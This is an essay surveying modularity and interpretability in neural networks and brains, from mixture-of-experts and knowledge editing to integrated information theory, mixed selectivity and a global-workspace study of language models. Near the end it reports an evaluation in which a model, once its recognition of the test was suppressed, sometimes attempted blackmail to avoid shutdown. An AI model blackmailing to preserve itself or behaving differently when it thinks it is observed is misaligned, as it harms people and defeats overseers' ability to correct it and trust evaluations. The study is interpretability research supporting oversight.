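Many large language models already contain separate parts. In a mixture-of-experts layer, several small networks called experts replace a single MLP, and a router sends each token to one or a few of them. The purpose is efficiency. According to Salatiello, an early version in 2017 increased a model's capacity a thousandfold with only a modest rise in computation. If each expert had a recognisable speciality, the division would also make it easier to tell which part of the model handles which kind of input.

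The evidence from before 2025 was mixed. Zoph and colleagues found in 2022 that some experts in the part of a model that reads the input specialised in punctuation, articles, proper names or numbers, but saw little specialisation in the part that writes the output. The developers of Mixtral, which Mistral AI released in December 2023, looked for experts in subjects such as biology or philosophy and found no obvious ones. The router's choices seemed to depend more on syntax. For instance, it sent the indentation in code to the same experts. The experts in OLMoE, an open model released in 2024, clearly specialised in certain kinds of text and certain words, more so than Mixtral's.

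Training partly explains why the specialities are hard to name. Developers usually penalise a router that overuses some experts, because idle experts waste hardware. If eight experts share the tokens equally, each gets about 12.5%, so no expert can specialise only in a subject that makes up 2% of the text. Mixtral also sends each token to two of eight experts in each of 32 layers, so even a clearly named expert contributes only a small part of any answer. A name like "punctuation" also describes only which tokens an expert receives, not how it processes them.

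### Changing one part at a time

The claim that modular design makes a system easier to maintain needs its own evidence. Even if a person can understand each module separately, they may not be able to repair it separately, because the other parts of a trained system adapt to the module's output, including its mistakes.

Suppose one part of a loan system estimates an applicant's income and always gets it 10% too high. A later part, trained on these estimates, learns to approve loans when the estimate is above 33,000, which corresponds to a true income of 30,000. If an engineer corrects the estimates, the system will reject people who earn between 30,000 and 33,000. Making the estimates more accurate has therefore made the system worse. Sculley and colleagues at Google described this problem in 2015 and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

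Readable rules can cause the same trouble. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) attributed the popularity of rule-based systems to their "seeming modularity", since a programmer can fix any failure by adding a rule. He noted that this works well at first, but each new rule is more likely to interact unexpectedly with the others as they accumulate. For example, NeSyViT's bathroom rule would also match most garages, so a new garage rule would have little effect unless it came before the bathroom rule.

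Researchers have measured side effects directly by editing facts in language models. In 2022, Meng and colleagues published ROME, which changes a single fact by adjusting the weights of one MLP layer. A model edited to place the Louvre in Rome will usually say so, and the first tests found little effect on unrelated facts. In 2023, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that those tests had missed many side effects. If a prompt mentioned the Louvre in passing and then asked about Barack Obama's origins, an edited model could answer "Rome". Cohen and colleagues showed the same year that edited models also often fail to update facts that follow from the new one. In 2024, Yang and colleagues reported that even one edit could ruin a model's general performance.

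Finding where a model stores a fact doesn't seem to help much with changing it either. Hase and colleagues found almost no relation between the layers that seemed to hold a fact and the layers where an edit worked best. By contrast, a module in Parnas's sense is both where a decision resides and where to change it.

In weight-sparse models, a circuit can be small without being a module, which is one reason changes can have side effects. The two units and two attention channels at the centre of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Changing these components could therefore affect other behaviour through the remaining 32. The bracket circuit uses six channels with 283 edges, and Gao and colleagues left out further components with another 1,217 edges.

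Adding a module to a neural network is safer than changing an existing one. Salatiello describes systems that freeze a trained network and add a new module for each new task. Training the new module can't damage earlier skills because it doesn't alter the weights they use. But the frozen part can't improve either, and the system grows with every task.

Gradient routing goes further by letting the trainer decide which part of the network will hold a capability. Normally, every training example adjusts all the weights. Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024 letting the trainer choose which weights each kind of example may adjust. They trained one network to compress images of handwritten digits so that one half of the compressed code represented the digits 0 to 4 and the other half 5 to 9. In language models, they routed selected text to a chosen set of units and deleted those units after training,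 which removed much of the corresponding ability. This also worked when they had labelled only part of the relevant text, apparently because the chosen units learned to process related text as well.

Shilov and colleagues refined the method in 2025 and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Relearning it took seven times as many training steps as it did with a method that suppresses knowledge after training. This is good evidence that training can confine a capability well enough for an engineer to remove it. But someone has to choose the capability in advance and label examples of it, and other skills that rely on the deleted part will get worse too. The method also doesn't show how the capability works, so it can help with maintenance but doesn't make the network easier to understand.

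### Modules that are opaque inside

Minsky thought large networks would have to divide in order to work well, rather than to be readable. In a homogeneous network, two activities that run at the same time interfere with each other unless the network splits into effectively disconnected parts. Splitting leaves less machinery for each activity, so if two tasks each have two subtasks, every subtask gets only a quarter of it. He expected large systems to form specialised clumps, densely connected inside and more sparsely connected to one another, and he wrote that connectionism needed some "Insulationism" to balance it. He presented these as suggestions and said there was not yet a theory of how many connections common sense requires.

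In Minsky's account, specialists develop internal codes that other parts of the mind can't interpret, so those parts have to use the specialists' results without knowing how they were produced. Managing parts work from summaries because the details would overwhelm them. Minsky therefore expected "incomprehensible representations at every level of the mind", even in a mind divided this way. On this view, modules are useful largely because the rest of the system can ignore what is inside them, and a person who knows only the interfaces understands the modules no better than the rest of the system does.

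Modular design still leaves much unexplained in systems that combine networks with symbolic programs. Salatiello describes a system built by Mao and colleagues in 2019 that answers questions about pictures. One module finds the objects and their attributes, another translates the question into a short program, and a third runs the program. A person can read the program and check each step. If the program counts red cubes and the answer is wrong, reading it narrows the fault to either the translation or what the vision module labeled a red cube. The program doesn't explain why the vision module made that mistake, and the label "red cube" may be as unreliable as the "bathtub" and "bed" labels on image filters.

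Agents built around a language model can also be modular, with separate modules for memory, tools and evaluation. An engineer can replace the calculator or inspect the stored memories without changing the rest. However, the language model usually makes the decisions, and the other modules interact with it as a single part that takes in text and returns text.

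## Whether cognition needs integrated circuits

The objection to modular design is that cognition may need integrated circuits, but "integrated" has several meanings in this debate:

- Causal irreducibility: nobody can cut the system in two without losing some of its causes and effects.
- Open-ended relevance: any piece of information may bear on any other.
- Mixed selectivity: single units respond to combinations of variables instead of one variable each.
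- Wide availability: information produced in one part reaches many others.

A system could have one of these properties without the others. Each property could make it impossible to divide the system into modules, impossible to describe it with readable rules, or both.

### Causal irreducibility

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed as a theory of consciousness, measures integration with a quantity called Φ (phi). An early version compares a whole system with its parts:

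Φ = information the whole carries about its previous state − total information each part carries about its own previous state

The parts are those produced by the cut that loses the least information, after adjusting for their sizes. Suppose two on-off units copy each other at every step. Their joint state gives 2 bits of information about their joint state one step earlier. Each unit's state alone gives no information about that unit's own past, so Φ is 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits. If each unit copies itself instead, the whole still gives 2 bits, but each part gives 1, so Φ is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0.

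The 2014 version of the theory makes cuts in one direction only, replacing the signals from one part to another with noise and leaving the signals in the other direction alone. In a feedforward network, no signals flow from later units back to earlier ones, so a cut in that direction changes nothing and Φ is zero, however complicated the network is. In the early version, Φ can be above zero without any feedback. For example, if one unit switches at random and a second copies it, the pair scores 1 bit.

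Three studies used Φ to ask whether evolution favours integrated brains. In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) simulated creatures called animats, with six sensors, four internal units and two motor units. The animats had to cross a maze of parallel walls with one door in each. A sensor showed whether the next door was to the right, but only while the animat stood in a doorway, so the best strategy required one bit of memory. Each of 64 runs started with 300 random genomes that encoded the animats' wiring. Over 50,000 generations, animats that got further through the maze had more offspring, with random mutations in their genomes.

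Across the 64 runs, the final animats' fitness had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the Φ of their most integrated group of units. The five other measures of information that Edlund and colleagues tried had correlations between 0.34 and 0.78.

Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the experiment with 126 runs and calculated the correlation within each run. The correlations averaged 0.69 but varied very widely. The minimum Φ found at each level of fitness showed a clearer pattern, rising as fitness rose. Above this minimum, Φ could vary without affecting fitness. They concluded that an animat must have some minimal complexity to reach a given fitness. They also showed that the complexity depended on selection. After 45,000 generations, the best fitness was 91% and the highest Φ was 1.57 bits. They then let animats reproduce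 regardless of performance, and within 1,000 generations these figures fell to 0.03% and 0.12 bits.

A minimum Φ among evolved animats doesn't prove that integration is necessary. One evolutionary process found these networks using 12 units, and it may have missed fit networks with a lower Φ. The control experiment shows that selection produced both fitness and Φ, not that one requires the other. The minimum also rose for measures unrelated to integration, including the information that the sensors carry about the next movement. All the measures came from recordings of animats in the maze, so part of the pattern may arise because animats with little varied activity don't get far.

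These two studies also used the early version of Φ, which doesn't require feedback. Edlund and colleagues report that the most integrated group usually consisted of sensors and motors. Their best animat reached 88% of maximum fitness with a navigation circuit they describe as feedforward, plus a memory unit that fed back to itself. Another animat, which used a feedback loop between memory and motors, reached only 74%. *Consciousness*, a 2015 article defending integrated information theory, describes the relation between Φ and adaptation in the maze experiments as monotonic. That description is too strong, given the spread Joshi and colleagues found.

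Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, used the newer version and varied the difficulty of the task. Their animats, which had two sensors, four hidden units and two motors, had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others while the blocks drifted sideways. The sensors had a gap between them, so only blocks at least three units wide could activate both at once. Each task had 50 runs of 60,000 generations, and fitness was the share of 128 blocks that the animat correctly caught or avoided.

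| Task | Catch | Avoid | Average correlation of Φ with fitness | Best fitness with Φ = 0 | Best fitness with Φ > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size 1 | Size 3 | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Size 1 | Size 2 | 0.21 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | Sizes 1 and 4 | Sizes 2 and 3 | 0.27 | 96.1% | 100% (temporarily) |
| 4 | Sizes 3 and 6 | Sizes 4 and 5 | 0.50 | 89.8% | 97.7% |

In Task 1, a single reading of both sensors can identify the larger block, and 7 of the 13 runs that ended with perfect fitness produced brains with a Φ of zero. In one of these runs, the brain became integrated, and losing this integration later made it fitter. Task 2 requires more memory, and only 6 of 22 perfect brains had a Φ of zero. Task 4 requires the most memory, and all eight runs that exceeded 90% fitness produced integrated brains. Disabling one sensor in Task 1 forced the animats to rely on memory, and their Φ rose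 to about the level of Task 4.

This is good evidence that integration is efficient. With only four hidden units, a brain has to use the same units for several purposes, and feedback lets combinations of units store information. But Albantakis and colleagues concede that a modular brain could solve any task if it had enough units and time steps. They also don't rule out a solution to Task 4 with four hidden units and a Φ of zero.

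Integration also made the animats harder to describe. The seven modular solutions to Task 1 all had the same functional wiring and similar logic, so an explanation of one would nearly explain the others. Five of the six integrated solutions shared a wiring diagram, but the logic and behaviour differed in all six. Albantakis and colleagues consider this variety an evolutionary advantage because a varied population is more likely to include animats that can cope with a new problem. They also note that modular systems are much simpler to design and understand, but that natural selection does not favour these qualities.

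### Unfolding a recurrent network

There is a general way to remove feedback from a network without changing what it does. A recurrent network applies the same function f at every step. For three inputs, its states are

s₁ = f(s₀, x₁), s₂ = f(s₁, x₂), s₃ = f(s₂, x₃)

Connecting three copies of f in a chain, each with its own input, gives a feedforward network with the same outputs as the original network for every sequence of three inputs. Its Φ is zero under the 2014 definition, even if the original's was high.

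The disadvantage of unfolding is that a network with n units needs about n × T units to cover T steps. A block in the catching tasks fell for 36 steps, so an unfolded animat would have 144 hidden units instead of four. The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. Unfolding an hour of its activity at 100 steps per second would take 360,000 copies of each neuron, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ neurons. A feedforward network of fixed size also can't handle sequences of unlimited length.

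Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, used this construction against theories that identify consciousness with a particular causal structure. If two systems behave identically but only one has feedback, no behavioural experiment can show that only one is conscious. They concluded that such theories are "either false or outside the realm of science". Critics replied that the argument wrongly excludes measurements of brain activity as evidence. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a related defence, that researchers may use what they already know about the inside of a human brain when comparing a person with a black box. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answered that integrated information theory separates experience from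 anything measurable. If so, nobody could trust people's reports of their experience, although the theory starts from those reports.

The replies concern consciousness and don't affect the point about behaviour. A system with a Φ of zero can perform any task of limited length that a recurrent network can, but for anything like a brain, this would clearly require impractically large resources.

Transformers show that a mostly feedforward design can be practical. A transformer computes each token in one pass through its layers, and no information flows from a later layer to an earlier one. Treated as a causal diagram, this pass has a Φ of zero. Integrated information theory applies to physical systems, however, so the Φ of a running model would depend on the computer chips. The model's output then becomes part of its next input, which makes it recurrent over a longer text. Programs save intermediate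 results from earlier tokens but could recompute them all from the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each step therefore adds at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, to what later steps can use.

A model's written reasoning is a narrow interface between steps, and people can read it. But it doesn't explain the computation within each step, and it may leave out things that affected the model's answer.

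A system with a Φ above zero can still have modules. In Simon's building, heat leaks both ways through every partition, so any cut would lose something, yet the rooms are nearly independent in the short run. Only strong dependence between all the parts would prevent a useful division. An integrated system can also have readable rules. The two units that copy each other have the highest Φ possible for two on-off units under the early definition, yet "swap the two values" describes them completely. A feedforward network, such as a language model, can have a Φ of zero and still be unreadable. Integration can make a system more economical and its solutions more varied.

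### Open-ended relevance

Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) makes the best-known argument that thought is only partly modular. Fodor thought perception was modular because it is "encapsulated", meaning it can use only a limited store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer than the other. It still looks longer after you have measured both, so the visual system evidently can't use what you know about their length.

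Fodor thought belief formation worked differently, and he modeled it on scientific reasoning. A scientist testing a hypothesis may find relevant evidence anywhere. A fact about plants could bear on a theory in astronomy if someone found the connection. Fodor called such reasoning "isotropic". He also called it "Quineian", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because how well a hypothesis is supported depends on features of the whole system of beliefs, such as its simplicity. A module that could consult only a fixed store of information would have neither property.

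The argument applies to rules as well as modules. A loan officer applying the rule "if steady job and has savings and no past default, then approve" might read in the newspaper that the applicant's employer is about to close. We could add an exception for failing employers, but the next surprise might be a flood, a lawsuit or a forged document. No fixed list of exceptions covers everything that could matter. Fodor's pessimistic conclusion for psychology was that the more global a mental process is, the less anyone understands it.

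Some critics object to the comparison with science. Scientists work in large communities and may take decades to notice a connection, while one person deciding something on one occasion considers very little. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argued in 2006 that the mind consists largely of modules, pointed out that a system might be open to any information over time and still consult only a small part of it on each occasion. This would demand much less of the system, but something would still have to select the right small part, a difficulty Fodor would have pressed.

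Open-ended relevance also doesn't require a direct connection between every pair of beliefs. A complete table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no statements has 2³⁰ − 1 independent entries, about 1.07 billion. If each statement depends directly on at most three others, a Bayes net can represent the same probabilities with at most 30 × 2³ = 240 numbers, and a person can check each number separately. Evidence about one statement can still change the probability of a distant one through a chain of links. However, calculating these probabilities exactly is NP-hard in general, and the designer has to include the right links in advance, because evidence about plants can't change the probability of a statement about astronomy if nothing in the net connects them.

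Another answer is to let many processes search at the same time. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars suggested in 2005 that specialised processes could each check whether they have something to contribute to the current problem, so no central process would have to examine every belief. The attention heads in a transformer do something comparable within a text. Each head uses one formula to score every earlier token against the current one, which takes about 50 million scores per head for a text of 10,000 tokens. Any passage can therefore affect any later one without a connection designed for that particular pair.

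Attention can search widely using a short, uniform procedure, though it may not find everything relevant. Its scores depend on learned features that are often hard to interpret, so we may be able to read the procedure without being able to predict its result.

Of the four senses, this one most weakens the claims about modules and rules. If Fodor is right, belief formation can't be a module with a fixed, limited store of information, and no short list of rules with fixed conditions can completely describe its conclusions. But a system could still have separate modules for memory, search and evaluation, as long as the search module can reach the whole memory. A person might also understand a rule such as "look for facts about the employer, and lower the estimate if they suggest the job will end", but to predict the system's answer, they would need to know which facts it would find.

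### Mixed selectivity

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is important for planning and flexible behaviour. Researchers who record from it often find neurons that are hard to label. For example, a neuron may respond to a particular object only if that object came first in a sequence and the animal is doing a certain task.

Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that such mixtures are useful. They analysed recordings from monkeys that saw two objects one after the other and then had to either recognise the sequence or reproduce it. Each sequence used two different objects from a set of four, so the two tasks gave 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. After removing each neuron's individual preference for one aspect of the task from the data, they could still read that aspect from the whole population.

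The advantage of mixing is easiest to see with the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of x and y is true. A later neuron that fires when a weighted sum of x and y is above a threshold can't compute it, for the same reason that Claude 3.5 Haiku needs an intermediate feature for "6 and 9". The weighted sums for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as those for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the neuron can't fire for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) without also firing for (0, 0) or (1, 1). Adding one unit that responds to the combination xy solves the problem.

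| x | y | xy | x + y − 2xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unit has to combine its inputs nonlinearly. One that merely added x and y would give the later neuron nothing new.

The benefit grows with the number of variables. A neuron that reads separate on-off variables can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two variables, 104 of the 256 functions of three, and 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four. The neuron could compute all of them if it also read a unit for every product of variables. But 20 variables would require 1,048,575 units, counting the variables themselves, so a brain can't have a unit for every combination. It would need mixtures of variables that happen to support many useful functions.

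Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many functions a later neuron could compute from the activity of the recorded neurons. The number was high when the monkeys answered correctly and fell sharply when they made mistakes. This supports the idea that the monkeys used the mixtures, although a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the change in activity.

Mixing also has a disadvantage if every combination has its own unrelated pattern, because what a later neuron learns about one combination doesn't help with the others. Bernardi and colleagues reported in 2020 that activity in the monkey prefrontal cortex and hippocampus had enough regular structure to avoid this. A readout trained to detect a variable in some conditions also worked in conditions it hadn't been trained on. The same population could still support many different functions, so mixed neurons can coexist with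 directions that each consistently represent one variable.

Mixed selectivity is compatible with both modules and the readable rule "exactly one of x and y". The units for x, y and xy could sit together in a module that receives two on-off values and returns one. But if the task depends on the combination of x and y, modules for x and y can't stay separate all the way to a simple weighted readout. Like distributed representations in artificial networks, mixed selectivity also undermines the practice of naming each unit and building rules from the names.

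### Wide availability in brains

According to global workspace theory, which Baars introduced in the 1980s, the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel and mostly without awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to the other processes for uses such as speech, memory and planning. Integration in this sense requires specialised parts for the workspace to connect.

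Networks of brain regions do seem to have both modules and connectors. One measure of how widely a region connects is its participation coefficient:

P = 1 − sum over all modules of (kₛ / k)²

Here k is the region's total number of connections and kₛ is the number that lead to module s. A region with 12 connections has a P of 0 if they all lead to one module, and a P of 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75 if they are spread evenly over four. Neuroscientists call regions with a high P connector hubs.

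In 2015, Bertolero, Yeo and D'Esposito compared such a network with more than 9,000 published brain-imaging experiments. The connector hubs were more active during tasks that involved more cognitive functions. Regions that connect mainly within their own module did not show the same increase. The researchers took this to mean that each module does largely the same work however many others a task involves, while the hubs coordinate the modules. This evidence is indirect, because a region's overall activity doesn't show what information it sends or receives.

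Warren and colleagues found in 2014 that patients with damage to brain regions that link many systems tended to have problems across many abilities, while damage to other well-connected regions had more limited effects. A system can therefore be modular and still have parts whose failure affects many of its functions. An engineer maintaining such a system might safely replace a specialised module but would have to be very careful with a part that links many modules.

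### A workspace in language models

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that language models have developed something similar. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal representations that a model is ready to put into words. They averaged the effect of small changes in a layer's activations on the model's present and later outputs over 1,000 texts. This gives a table J for each layer, and the method, which they call the Jacobian lens, calculates

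word scores = W × J × h

where h is the list of activations at one token and W is the table the model itself uses to turn its final activations into words. (The full version also rescales the numbers.) The words with the highest scores are those the activations tend to make the model say, now or later. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the layer, and combinations of a few such directions make up what the paper calls the J-space.

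The method selects for words the model may say, so it is unsurprising that changing these directions changes what the model reports. The tests of silent reasoning are more informative. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of "spider" and "ant" and left everything else unchanged, the answer became 6. On 50 similar questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

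They also tested whether different processes could use the same representation. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the right ones for China. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It mostly failed when the original word was weak in the lens, as number words usually were.

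Some tasks didn't depend on these directions. The researchers gave the model passages that didn't name their own language and replaced, for example, the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens in every case, so, as with linear probes, finding a concept didn't show that the model was using it. Swapping the directions tested whether the concept influenced the output, and the labels on NeSyFOLD's image filters had no such test.

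A broader test removed the ten strongest directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this test reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge questions or sentiment judgments. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

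The J-space is small. About 25 of its directions were typically active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. In one test, the researchers split concept representations into the part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the variation, and the part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part.

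The weights also seem to favour these directions. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified them up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and about 1% of the attention heads were especially good at copying them between tokens. In a separate experiment, the researchers inserted a concept into the activations and asked the model whether it noticed one. Switching off these copying heads reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%. In ordinary text, it changed the model's predicted next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads.

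This is good evidence that some information in these models is widely available and some isn't, but it is weaker evidence for modules. Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the processing outside the J-space divides into separate specialised parts, and they note that the sharing happens as information passes up the layers, without the feedback that the theory describes in brains. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory, commented on the findings at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Their commentary is not entirely independent of the work, because their questions during drafting led to changes in Anthropic's report. The explainer *J-Space* describes a small reproduction on an open model and concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

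The workspace contains predicates with ordinary names that people can read, and engineers could use it to notice reasoning that a model leaves out of its answer. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials. After the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, which suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

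The list of words is still far from a set of rules. The lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and some of its readings make no sense to people. The list also doesn't show how the concepts fit together, the problem Fodor and Pylyshyn raised about adding up patterns. Automatic processing can also bypass the J-space, so a rule that uses only these words could miss the cause of a behaviour.

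Wide availability is therefore compatible with both modules and readable rules. In brains, it seems to depend on modules. In language models, it makes some of the predicates easier to read, but the lens still cannot put most of the activity into words.
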